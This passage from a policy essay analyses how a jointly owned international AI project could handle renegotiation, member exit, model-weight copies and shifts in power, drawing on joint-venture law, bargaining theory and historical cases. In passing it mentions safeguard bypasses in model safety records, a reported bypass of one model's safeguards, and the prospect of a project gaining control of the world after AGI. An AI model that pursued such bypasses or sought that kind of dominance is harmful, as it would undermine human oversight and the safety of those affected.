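Intelsat is closer in this respect because its members were states. But unlike EFAI, it had one dominant member, the US, which could give up its majority and still have the largest share. The US also gained little power over the other members by having satellites in orbit, whereas the holder of a powerful AI system might no longer need its partners.

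The two cases also bear on when to renegotiate. MacAskill's draft treaty ties its definitive terms partly to the arrival of AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about who should judge whether AGI had arrived, handed the decision to a panel and then stopped linking payments to AGI. Members of a shared project could declare AGI early or deny that it had arrived, depending on whether new terms would help or hurt them. A fixed date leaves less to argue about. Intelsat's talks opened less than five years after its founding, when the US still needed other countries' cooperation. An early date would likewise let an AI project renegotiate while its strongest member still needed the others, though members would know less about what the technology could do.

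Members also need to decide which terms apply while they renegotiate. Intelsat's interim terms remained in force for the four years between the first conference and the new treaty. If interim terms give A 60 a year and B 40, and a fair replacement would give each 50, every year of delay transfers 10 from B to A, or 40 over four years, without A having to reject anything. The founders could reduce A's incentive to delay by agreeing that the new split will apply from the date talks were due to end, even if they run longer.

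## Who keeps what when a joint venture ends?

Intelsat's members, like Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed on new terms. Partners that can't agree have to settle who takes over the business, what the others get for their shares, and what each may do afterwards. Companies often settle these questions in the founding contract, before anyone knows who will want to leave.

| Exit term | What it means | Common weakness |
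|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption right | A partner must offer its shares to the others before selling to an outsider | Outsiders may not bid if a partner can simply match them |
| Put option | A partner can make the other buy its shares | The other may not have the money |
| Call option | A partner can make the other sell | A price fixed in advance may be far from the true value |
| Buy-sell clause | One partner names a price, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it | It can favour the partner with more cash or information |
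| Licence after exit | A former partner can keep using technology it doesn't own | It may not cover later improvements |
| Non-compete clause | A former partner must stay out of the business for a time | Competition authorities may shorten it |

### Naming a price without knowing who will pay it

Under a buy-sell clause, also called a Texas shootout, one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price, much as one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Suppose A and B each own half of a business that would be worth 100 to A and 140 to B as sole owner. If A names a price of 50 for a half, B buys, because half is worth 70 to B. If A named 30, B would buy A's half for less than the 50 it is worth to A. If A named 90, B would sell and A would overpay.

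The business can still go to the wrong partner. A might name 60, hoping that B values the business highly. If it is worth only 110 to B, B will sell, because 60 is more than the 55 its half is worth. A then owns the business although B values it more. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) points out this flaw. *Efficient Partnership Dissolution Under Buy-Sell Clauses* (de Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2008) shows that one remedy is for the partners to bargain first over who will choose, because the business then goes to the partner who values it more.

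Unequal cash causes a different problem. If the business is worth 140 to B but B can raise only 30, A can name a price of 35 for a half share. B can't afford to buy, so it has to sell its half, which is worth 70 to it, for 35. Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, warn of such predatory offers. They suggest giving the other partner enough time to find the money, which practitioners put at 30 to 60 days, or letting it pay out of the business's later profits.

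Better information can be worth as much as cash. Suppose A manages the business and knows whether it is worth 160 or 40, while B knows only that the two are equally likely. If B names a price of 50 for a half share, A buys B's half when the business is worth 160, and B ends up with 50. When the business is worth 40, A sells, and B loses 10 because it pays 50 to become the sole owner. B's average result is 20, compared with 50 if it had kept its half, and no other price gives B a better average.

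### Why equal shares are easier to dissolve

Cramton and colleagues proved that a procedure can always give a business to the partner that values it most if the partners' shares are close enough to equal, but that no procedure can guarantee this if a single party owns everything.

The proof assumes that each partner knows only its own valuation, and that all valuations come independently from the same known distribution. It also assumes that every partner has enough cash and values an extra dollar the same however many it has. Each partner must expect to do at least as well by taking part as by keeping its share.

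A sole owner knows it can only sell, so it has reason to exaggerate what the business is worth to it, while the buyer has reason to understate its value. They may fail to trade even when the buyer values the business more. A partner with half the shares could end up buying or selling, so if it exaggerates, it may have to buy at too high a price.

How close to equal the shares must be depends on the distribution. With two partners, and every valuation between zero and some maximum equally likely, a partnership in which one partner holds a share r can end efficiently if

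r² + (1 − r)² ≤ 2/3.

The larger partner can hold up to about 79%, but reaching that limit takes a complicated bidding game in which the smaller partner pays the larger one before the bidding starts. The limit is 57.7% in a simple auction where the winner pays the loser half of the price for the whole business, because a partner with a larger share than that would not agree to such a payment.

For n partners, the shares, each raised to the power n/(n − 1), must add up to no more than n/(n + 1). If the nine founders in MacAskill's proposal owned the whole project in the proportions he suggests, the US would hold 78%. The sum would be 0.895, just under the limit of 0.9. A simple auction would work only if no founder held more than about 13%.

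But the assumptions fit governments badly. What a country would lose by selling depends on who buys, and the members' valuations would probably rise and fall together as they learned what the technology could do. Unequal information matters much more when one partner's information affects what the business is worth to another, according to Moldovanu's *How to Dissolve a Partnership* (2002).

### What people do with these clauses

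Lawyers often include buy-sell clauses in contracts, but partners seldom use them. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of American real-estate companies in which all 33 respondents included such clauses and 82% said they rarely or never used them. Carlsberg had a buy-sell clause with Scottish & Newcastle, its partner in a Russian brewing venture, but instead joined Heineken in buying the whole of Scottish & Newcastle. The takeover took months of costly negotiation.

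A partner may avoid using a buy-sell clause because it could gain more from an ordinary offer. Suppose two equal partners, A and B, own a deadlocked business that is worth nothing until one of them takes over, when it will be worth 100. The best price A can name under the clause is 50. If A can instead make a single final offer, it could offer to buy B's half for 1 and hope to keep 99.

Brooks and colleagues tested this with 116 people. Each pair owned a business worth 150 or 400 tokens, which would be worth 100 more with one owner. One partner made a final offer, which could be to buy, to sell, or to let the other partner choose whether to buy or sell at a named price (a buy-sell offer). In every condition, most people (62% to 94%) made an ordinary offer to buy or sell. The table shows how often the other partner refused, leaving the pair as co-owners.

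| Who knew what the business was worth | Refusals when it was worth 150 | Refusals when it was worth 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners | 14% | 16% |
| Only the partner receiving the offer | 24% | 51% |
| Only the partner making the offer | 26% | 39% |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that partners with similar abilities and finances should make the clause compulsory. In their model, a partner who is both better informed and better able to run the business can use the clause to take most of the gain, which is a reason for caution in such cases.

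People may also be more honest than theory predicts. Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal (2012), in *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory*, found that many subjects named their true valuation, especially under the buy-sell clause. As a result, the clause did slightly better than an auction at giving the asset to the partner who valued it more.

*Dissolving an ambiguous partnership* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2023) may be the closest experiment to an AI project, because nobody knew the odds of success. In it, 220 people bargained in pairs over an asset that would pay either €20 or nothing. When the pairs could bargain freely for five minutes, 32% reached no agreement and got nothing for the asset. In similar experiments with known odds, more than 90% had agreed. Both an auction and a buy-sell clause prevented deadlock, but each gave the asset to the partner that valued it more in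 at most two-thirds of cases. The stakes were small and most subjects were students, so the size of these effects may not carry over to governments.

### Siemens leaves Areva

Siemens and the French company Areva combined their nuclear reactor businesses in 2001 to form Areva NP, with Siemens owning 34%. According to GPS Daily's *Siemens says received EUR1.62bn for Areva NP stake*, Siemens later sought a direct stake in Areva, but the French government, Areva's majority shareholder, refused. In January 2009 Siemens used a put option to make Areva buy its shares in the venture. Within days, according to Areva (2011), Siemens was openly discussing a new nuclear company with Russia's Rosatom.

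An independent expert valued the shares at €1.62 billion, and Areva paid that amount in March 2011. The arbitrators could still raise or lower the price by up to 40%. In May they found that Siemens had not fully met its obligations and ordered it to pay Areva €648 million, the full 40%, plus interest (Siemens, 2011). The breach was the talks with Rosatom, according to the law firm Bär & Karrer (2013). Siemens still kept €972 million before interest, so the put option had protected most of its investment.

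Areva NP kept all the assets, know-how and staff. The contract also barred Siemens from competing for 8 to 11 years after Siemens gave up joint control. The arbitrators cut this to four years. In 2012 the European Commission accepted a commitment to cut the ban to three years for products that Areva NP made itself and to remove it for all others.

Fieldfisher's *Post-term non-compete and confidentiality clauses* explains the Commission's reasoning. The Commission thought Siemens's promise not to use the venture's technical know-how would be enough to protect it. But Siemens could not forget the venture's confidential business information when making its own decisions, so it had to stay out of the market until that information was out of date, which the Commission put at three years. Fieldfisher questions why a promise should be enough to protect secret technology. The case did not test this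 because, as Nuclear Engineering International notes, Siemens had already announced that it was leaving the nuclear business.

### Danone loses Wahaha

The French food company Danone and the Chinese drinks maker Wahaha became partners in 1996. Danone held 51% of their joint ventures, which eventually numbered 39, and an agreement reserved the Wahaha brand for them. Danone accused Wahaha's founder, Zong Qinghou, of selling drinks under the same brand through companies outside the ventures, according to Shanghai Daily's *Danone, Wahaha split*.

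Danone reached a deal to buy out its partner, but it collapsed in 2007 after Danone told Wahaha to stop selling the unauthorised products. Zong called the deal a hostile takeover and said its ¥4 billion valuation was too low (NutraIngredients, *Danone splits from Wahaha; not talking to Mead*, 2009). The partners then fought at least 25 legal cases in five countries. Danone lost a ruling over the brand agreement in December 2007 (DairyReporter, *Court rules against Danone in Wahaha battle*, 2007).

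In September 2009 Danone agreed to sell its 51% stake to its Chinese partners. *Danone, Wahaha reach a settlement in beverage dispute* (Xiao, 2009) reports a price of €300 million. That was less than a fifth of the $2.6 billion that Wahaha's lawyers said Danone had demanded. *Swedish Arbitration Court Rules in Favor of Danone* (China Briefing) reports that a Stockholm tribunal found Wahaha had broken its promises on confidentiality and competition. The settlement left that ruling without practical effect.

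Both contracts restricted competition, but Areva was better placed to benefit from its clause. It was buying the shares of the partner that had broken the contract, so the arbitrators could in effect cut the price. Danone was the injured partner and also the one that wanted to leave. Wahaha could keep selling drinks outside the venture during the dispute, and Danone gave up its claims to get out.

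### Dividing an AI project

Applying these clauses to a shared AI project is an inference. Its assets differ mainly in whether more than one member can keep them.

| Asset | Who could keep it | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The members could divide or sell them | Their price, since they lose value quickly |
| Buildings and power supply | The country where they stand | Compensation for others that helped to pay |
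| Model weights | Every member, by taking a copy | Who may sell, change or share the model |
| Training code | Every member | Whether a former member may use it to train a successor |
| Data | Every member, unless privacy law or a licence forbids it | Whether a departing member can withdraw what it supplied |
| Staff | No member, since people choose where to work | Limits on hiring them and on what they may reveal |
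| Safety records | Every member that keeps the weights | Who hears about flaws that come to light later |

Data is hard to withdraw from a shared model. The other members can delete their copies, but this doesn't undo the data's effect on a model already trained on it. Safety records cover test results, accidents and known ways around the model's safeguards. A country that runs the model without these records could repeat a failure that others have already seen. They would also help an attacker, so members might want to keep exchanging them after a split but limit who can read them.

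The theorem on dissolving partnerships applies to an asset that only one partner can own. Model weights can be copied, so no partner has to buy out another, and the dispute is instead over what each may do with its copy.

Exclusivity matters most when members want to sell the model. Suppose a single seller would earn 100, while two competing sellers would earn 30 each. Both members would do better if one took exclusive rights and paid the other 50. But if each country wants the model for its own schools and hospitals, one country's copy does little to reduce the value of the other's. Military use is different because a copy held by one country can make another less safe.

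Each extra copy also raises the risk of theft. If each copy had an independent 2% chance of being stolen each year, nine copies would have about a 17% chance of at least one theft in a year. The project could inspect its members' security and enforce limits on use while they belonged to it. A former member could refuse inspections, and ending its licence would not stop its copy from running.

The hardest question is probably who may train the next model. A project could let a former member run the current model but forbid it to build on the weights or code, much as Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods ends before its rights to the models. The Commission's distinction between technical know-how and business information would help little here, because engineers can't forget a training method, just as Siemens couldn't forget Areva NP's business information. A three-year ban on competing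 could also cover several generations of models and might keep a country out permanently, whereas Siemens could have returned to a market that changed slowly.

### What a departing member takes with it

A right to keep a copy of the model raises every member's outside option, but not equally. Suppose a project is worth 100. If they left with nothing, A could make 40 and B could make 20. A current copy would add 30 for A, which has plenty of computers, and 10 for B, which has few. A year-old copy would add half as much. The shares below follow Nash's rule.

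| What a member can take | A's outside option | B's outside option | Joint surplus | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| A year-old copy | 55 | 25 | 20 | 65 | 35 |
| A current copy | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| A current copy, but only for A | 70 | 20 | 10 | 75 | 25 |

Giving both members a current copy moves 10 from B to A and leaves neither with a reason to stay, even though it looks fair. If joining cost B 35, B would join under a rule that departing members take nothing, but not under one that gives everyone a current copy. Giving departing members an older copy is a compromise that offers them some protection without letting them leave with the latest model the day it is finished.

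The advice for B changes in the last row, where A hosts the computers and could copy the weights whatever the rules were. B is then better off with a right to its own copy, because it receives 30 instead of 25. A contract could also treat expulsion differently from departure by giving a current copy to a member that the others force out without good reason.

### Leaving MacAskill's project

MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members could therefore withdraw only if the parties had intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied it, and they would have to give at least 12 months' notice.

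The Forethought note comes closest to exit terms in its treatment of countries outside the project. A country that left would presumably become one of them. To remain in good standing, it would have to refrain from cyberattacks on members and keep to the project's limit on large training runs. In return, it would receive a small share of the profits, the option to buy access to some of the models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

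Together these rules amount to a non-compete clause with no end date. They would weigh heavily on a small country that imports its chips, particularly because one benefit of membership is the right to buy the most advanced ones. They would weigh less on the US, whose companies design most of those chips.

Under the treaty text, a two-thirds vote would be enough to decide whether a country was in good standing. MacAskill's summary also requires the founders' separate consent for major decisions, but the treaty text omits this. If the US left and kept the votes attached to its 52% of the equity, it could block any finding against itself. MacAskill does not specify whether a departing member would keep its votes, or whether it could sell its equity and at what price, whereas Intelsat's treaty gave members a formula to start from.

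The draft also has no rule on who would own or run the computers if the country hosting them left. The kill switches and divided weights that might protect the other members appear in the proposal but not in the treaty text.

Because the project would own the models, a departing member would have no obvious right to a copy. If a host could make one anyway, a rule that departing members take nothing would restrain New Zealand much more than the US.

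## What should be expected of a shared AI project as members' capabilities grow?

The disputes in a shared AI project will depend largely on which members' capabilities grow. The leading member may pull further ahead, a weaker one may catch up, or all of them may grow together. The table applies Nash's rule to invented figures for two members, with A as the leader. No shared AI project has run long enough to test any forecast, so forecasts have to be inferred from bargaining models and from the record of mines, joint ventures, fighter aircraft and satellites.

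| | Joint value | A's outside option | B's outside option | Joint surplus | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| A pulls ahead | 100 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| B catches up | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Both grow, but the project does not | 100 | 55 | 35 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Both grow, and so does the project | 150 | 55 | 35 | 60 | 85 | 65 |

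Growth shrinks the surplus in every case except the last, where the project grows too.

### What could members do alone in 2026?

Members would start from very unequal positions. By the count that Abecassis and colleagues use, the US had AI computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025. China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 combined, about 7% of the US total. Europe plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

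Catching up would take far more than that. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a group of mid-sized countries would have to spend about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier. More than half would pay for about 3 million chips and the data centres to house them. Staff would cost another $65 billion, partly because the project would have to compensate researchers for the shares they gave up by leaving American companies.

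Abecassis and colleagues project a much lower cost of $20.6 billion, but only for one leading computing cluster in 2028. Leicht's total also includes experiments, salaries and $80 billion to maintain support among voters and local communities. Leicht admits that the estimates for chips and data centres could be far off, but even a tenth of the total would be dozens of times EFAI's opening round.

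For most countries, the realistic outside option is therefore to buy access to American models. In June 2026, the US government briefly took that option away. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that Anthropic gave governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version.

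Anthropic received the order on 12 June. It covered foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it thought the flaw was too minor to justify a recall.

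The Commerce Department had used export controls, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The government did not publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). After two weeks, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It later lifted the restrictions.

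Leicht argues that the harm to allies was a side effect of domestic policy, and that Washington had not seriously considered it. If so, the allies had little chance to bargain, because nobody was asking them for anything. The episode also suggests that foreign engineers at a joint laboratory on American soil could lose access to their own project's model in an evening.

An unreliable supply of American models lowers other countries' outside options. This makes a project without the US more attractive to them, but it also weakens their position in talks with the US. Under Nash's rule, a country's share falls by half as much as its outside option does.

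### If the leader pulls ahead

Trouble can start before the leader has grown, because members that expect to lose power have reason to act while they still can. The political scientist James Fearon used this reasoning in 1995 to explain why states sometimes fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict. To avoid war, a state that is weak now but will soon be strong can offer its rival everything there is to share today. But it can't credibly promise to be generous later, because it will then do better by breaking its word. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rival attacks first.

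In an AI project, B could block A's growth without a war. For example, the Netherlands might withhold lithography machines, or four of the nine founders in MacAskill's proposal might refuse to let the project deploy a new model.

Suppose a project yields 100 in each of eleven periods, and A and B now receive 50 each. If A grows after the first period, it can take 70 in each later period, so B gets 50 now and 30 in each of the other ten, or 350 in total. If B blocks A's growth now, the dispute wastes 10 in every period, but each side gets 45 in all eleven, or 495. A would like to pay B not to block, but even if A gives B all 100 today, B gets only 400, which is less than it gets by blocking. B therefore blocks, and together they end up with 990 instead of 1,100. B would let A grow if it could believe a promise of 45 in each later period, but A could still take 70 once it had grown.

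A can more easily compensate B for a smaller shift. If A's growth would cut B's later share only to 40, A could give B 95 today. B's total would then be 95 plus 400, the same 495 it would get by blocking. This works partly because the project ends. If it ran for more than twelve periods, even giving B the full 100 today would not make up for its later losses.

If the shift is slower, A can also give B enough to keep it from blocking, even if B ends up just as weak. Suppose B's share falls by 2 each period, from 50 to 30. B can still block at any time, which freezes the split and leaves each side with 5 less per period from then on. A has to give B 65 in the first period, then 61, 57, 53 and 49. After that, B's ordinary share, which falls from 40 to 30, is enough to keep B from blocking. B receives 495 in all, and A never has to give more than 65 in one period. B can rely on the later amounts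 because it can still block if A fails to deliver one.

Powell states the general rule by comparing what each side can secure for itself if bargaining breaks down. Let a be the total that A can secure from now on, a′ the total it will be able to secure from the next period on, and b the total that B can secure now. V is the value of everything still to be shared, and δ is the discount factor. Bargaining fails if

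δa′ − a > V − (a + b).

The left side is the shift in power from one period to the next, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. In the example, there is no discounting, V is 1,100, and a and b are both 495, so the surplus is 110. A can secure 700 after it grows, so the shift is 205, which is larger than the surplus. When B's later share is 40 instead of 30, the shift is 105, which is just below the surplus.

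The rule suggests that members should be able to adjust their terms often. If capabilities grow steadily, members that bargain after every training run will face a smaller shift each time than members that meet every five years. Frequent talks won't help if one run produces most of the change.

Better information about each other's plans might not help either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

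Ordinary economic growth is seldom fast enough to cause such a breakdown. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call economic shifts of the necessary size and speed "exceedingly rare". Most leaders should therefore be able to offer their partners enough to keep them patient, unless AI makes growth much faster than in the past.

Once the leader has pulled ahead, who asks for new terms will probably depend on who controls the project. The fighter programmes suggest that a leader is more likely to demand more say, or to leave, if it shares control with near-equals. If the leader already has a majority of the votes, as the US would in MacAskill's project, smaller members would probably be the ones asking for new terms. The fighter programmes support this forecast only weakly, because there are just a handful of them.

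### If a follower catches up

A member that catches up will want more votes, more of the research or its own copy of the model, and will be better able to leave if the others refuse. Intelsat is the most encouraging precedent, because its members stayed together after the US gave up its majority. But the other members still had no satellite system of their own, so the case does not show how a leader would respond to a partner that had become a competitor.

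A leader that expects a follower to become a competitor has reason to share less know-how. Italy has already accused Britain of holding back know-how in their joint fighter programme with Japan. If the other members respond by sharing less too, the project will produce less, giving the follower another reason to leave. Even with open sharing, the follower may not catch up quickly, since Chinese carmakers owed only about 8% of their improvement in quality to shared ownership.

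Fixed voting weights would make this pattern harder to manage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends them because, if each person had a vote, a country might be able to take over the project after AGI by multiplying its population, for instance with digital citizens. The note concedes that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate. A follower that had doubled its contribution would then have a good reason to reopen the treaty or leave it.

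The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan only three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of Britain or the US. Any party could end the treaty with two years' notice, and Japan did so (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Intelsat's adjustable shares and cap on votes might suit an AI project better.

If the terms stay fixed, the follower is more likely to leave than the old leader. The old leader could also leave if it thinks its partners are learning more from it than it gains from them, but most known outcomes of American–Japanese joint ventures did not fit the pattern of one partner learning from the other and then taking over.

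### If all the members grow

When all members grow at the same rate, none has a strong case for a larger share. They are more likely to ask for freedom to work with others or build their own models. Microsoft and OpenAI moved toward this kind of freedom as each found alternatives to the other. The member most likely to leave is the one whose needs have moved furthest from what the project provides, much as General Motors left the plant it shared with Toyota when the two could not agree on a future product.

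Members' outside options could all improve at once even if none of them did any research. Winter-Levy and co-authors call the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, every member can do nearly as well with a free model and has little reason to share the cost of a joint one. Intelsat faced a similar problem when its richer members gained access to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables.

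Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the project would try to stay ahead by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This should keep the members together as long as larger runs produce much better models. But if new methods improve models more than scale does, the project will have spent a great deal on an advantage that its members can get elsewhere.

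### Can a joint project last?

MacAskill tentatively considers a joint project feasible and desirable. The argument for its durability is that the US would give up little. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says other members would have real influence over only a few decisions, making the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. In return, the US would get money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips.

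How much these benefits matter depends on what American leaders expect from AI. If they expect it to be about as important as electricity, sharing the cost is a strong attraction. If they expect it to improve itself very rapidly, they will be willing to pay much more to go alone, but other countries will also be willing to make more serious threats. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders expect rapid self-improvement, but that they probably won't expect it.

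Abecassis and colleagues argue for a partnership without the US. They say the investment would have some value even if the project fell short of the frontier, because it would bring researchers home and leave members with computers, data and companies that know how to use AI, all of which would still be useful if progress slowed. They add that partners with different interests would find it harder than a single country to withhold the technology from everyone else.

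Leicht doubts that it is worth paying to build a model weaker than the best American ones. Other countries can buy the American models as long as the US keeps supplying them, and Leicht argues that a weaker model would not protect them if it stopped. Abecassis and colleagues partly agree, saying that only frontier-level models would make members less dependent. But Leicht's argument leaves out the case in which American access is reliable most of the time. A country that lost access for two weeks would benefit from having a model that was six months behind.

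Leicht also expects members to defect. Building a frontier model might take two years, during which the original enthusiasm would fade and AI might become less popular with voters. Meanwhile, the US could approach members one at a time. For example, it might offer Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse. The remaining members could make a counter-offer, but they would outbid the US only if they valued keeping Britain more than the US valued its departure.

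Leicht's remedy is to make members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and computers, and to stop them from withdrawing their equity early. These commitments would serve as hostages, but they would also expose members to hold-up once made. Leicht concludes that governments will not attempt anything on the necessary scale.

EFAI supports that last prediction so far. Seven governments launched it less than six months after Leicht's essay, with a budget hundreds of times smaller. A small, open research project may hold together well, because a member would gain little by taking its results and leaving. For the same reason, it would give its members little protection if they lost access to American models.

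Finke studies treaties that would limit AI development, and considers allowing the limits to be relaxed once countries have created a single global project. Finke questions whether governments would have the political will to start one, since a successful project might become powerful compared with any one signatory, and it would be unusual for a government to want that. If relaxing the limits also required a particular country to take part, that country could keep everyone else's limits in force by staying out.

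Finke recommends that a member wanting to leave such a treaty give four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study have longer notice periods. In a shared project, four months would give the other members some time to replace the departing member's computers, but probably not enough to replace its chip factories.

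### Priorities inside a jointly owned AI

Members' influence over a shared AI could change even if none of them became more capable. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider an AI that makes decisions for several owners. If the owners have different aims but agree about how the world works, the AI can give each owner's interests a fixed weight. If they disagree about this, fixed weights can leave all of them expecting less than they would under another policy. The best policies shift weight over time towards the owner whose predictions prove more accurate.

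In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half is worth 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, which is 90% of 30. Both therefore prefer the second policy before they see the cake. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's interests should count nine times as much as Bob's, because she gave that outcome nine times the probability that Bob did.

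Two governments might disagree in this way about whether larger training runs or new methods will produce the best AI. Both could sign a deal that gave more influence to whichever proved right, but the government that was wrong would later have reason to break it. Likewise, Bob has nothing after the red cake appears, and he can point out that two halves would be worth 40 in total instead of 30.

Critch and Russell show which policies the owners should choose in advance, but not how to hold them to that choice. They also assume that the owners know each other's beliefs, but governments might misstate theirs to get better terms. If the AI carried out the agreement and no owner could retrain it alone, the agreement would be harder to break than an ordinary treaty.

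### Where the analogy is weakest

A shared project among states might have no court that could stop its strongest member. In Finke's scenario, the main penalty for breaking an AI agreement is a damaged reputation. A good reputation matters most to a country that still needs to trade with the others, and Finke is unsure whether a country with advanced AI would still need to.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would rely on property law instead. People and governments around the world would buy shares in an AI company, probably an American one, and the US would promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell. Foreign shareholders would then be in much the same position as the investors Vernon described, with the US as the host country. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the US broke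 its promise.

Influential American shareholders would also have reason to defend everyone's property rights. But a host government can cut foreigners off from the technology without taking their shares. The US order of June 2026 took effect within hours, without changing who owned Anthropic.

Security is harder to divide than profit. Powell notes that two states could settle even an indivisible prize by drawing lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war but without the destruction. But nobody could make the loser accept the result, so the commitment problem would remain. The need for security can also hold a project together. Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea and Britain would reliably join a project without the US, partly because they need security guarantees. The same need would give them a reason to stay in a US-led project.

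AI that speeds up its own research could shift power much faster than in any of the historical cases. If A's capabilities double every six months and B's double every year, the ratio of A's capabilities to B's doubles each year. It would grow sixteenfold in four years, the time Intelsat's members took to replace their interim terms. Leicht expects AI agents to outnumber human staff at a leading developer in 2027. A developer that keeps its best agents for itself could therefore continue to widen its lead.

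The faster research would at first benefit the joint project, and would change the balance between members only if one of them could take control of the computers and the model. The project might also become more powerful than all of its members. Forethought's note on world government argues that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could end up governing the world in practice. The members' outside options would then matter much less than who controlled the project's board.

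Shared danger gives members a reason to stay that a mining company or a carmaker lacks. Suppose A receives 75 in the project and could make 90 alone, but leaving would start a race with a 20% chance of a disaster that left A with nothing. Leaving is then worth 72 on average, so A stays. If A thinks the chance is 10%, leaving is worth 81 and A goes. The danger therefore keeps the strongest member in the project only if that member believes the danger is serious and thinks leaving would increase it. A government that trusted its own engineers more than its partners' might leave because it thought that would be safer.

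Weaker members could also use the danger as a threat. MacAskill mentions that countries outside an American project might threaten to race ahead with less care unless the US let them in. Finke is more hopeful, because fear of nuclear war led states to accept inspections that they might otherwise have considered intrusive. But fear may not be enough, since Finke also notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would prefer slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.
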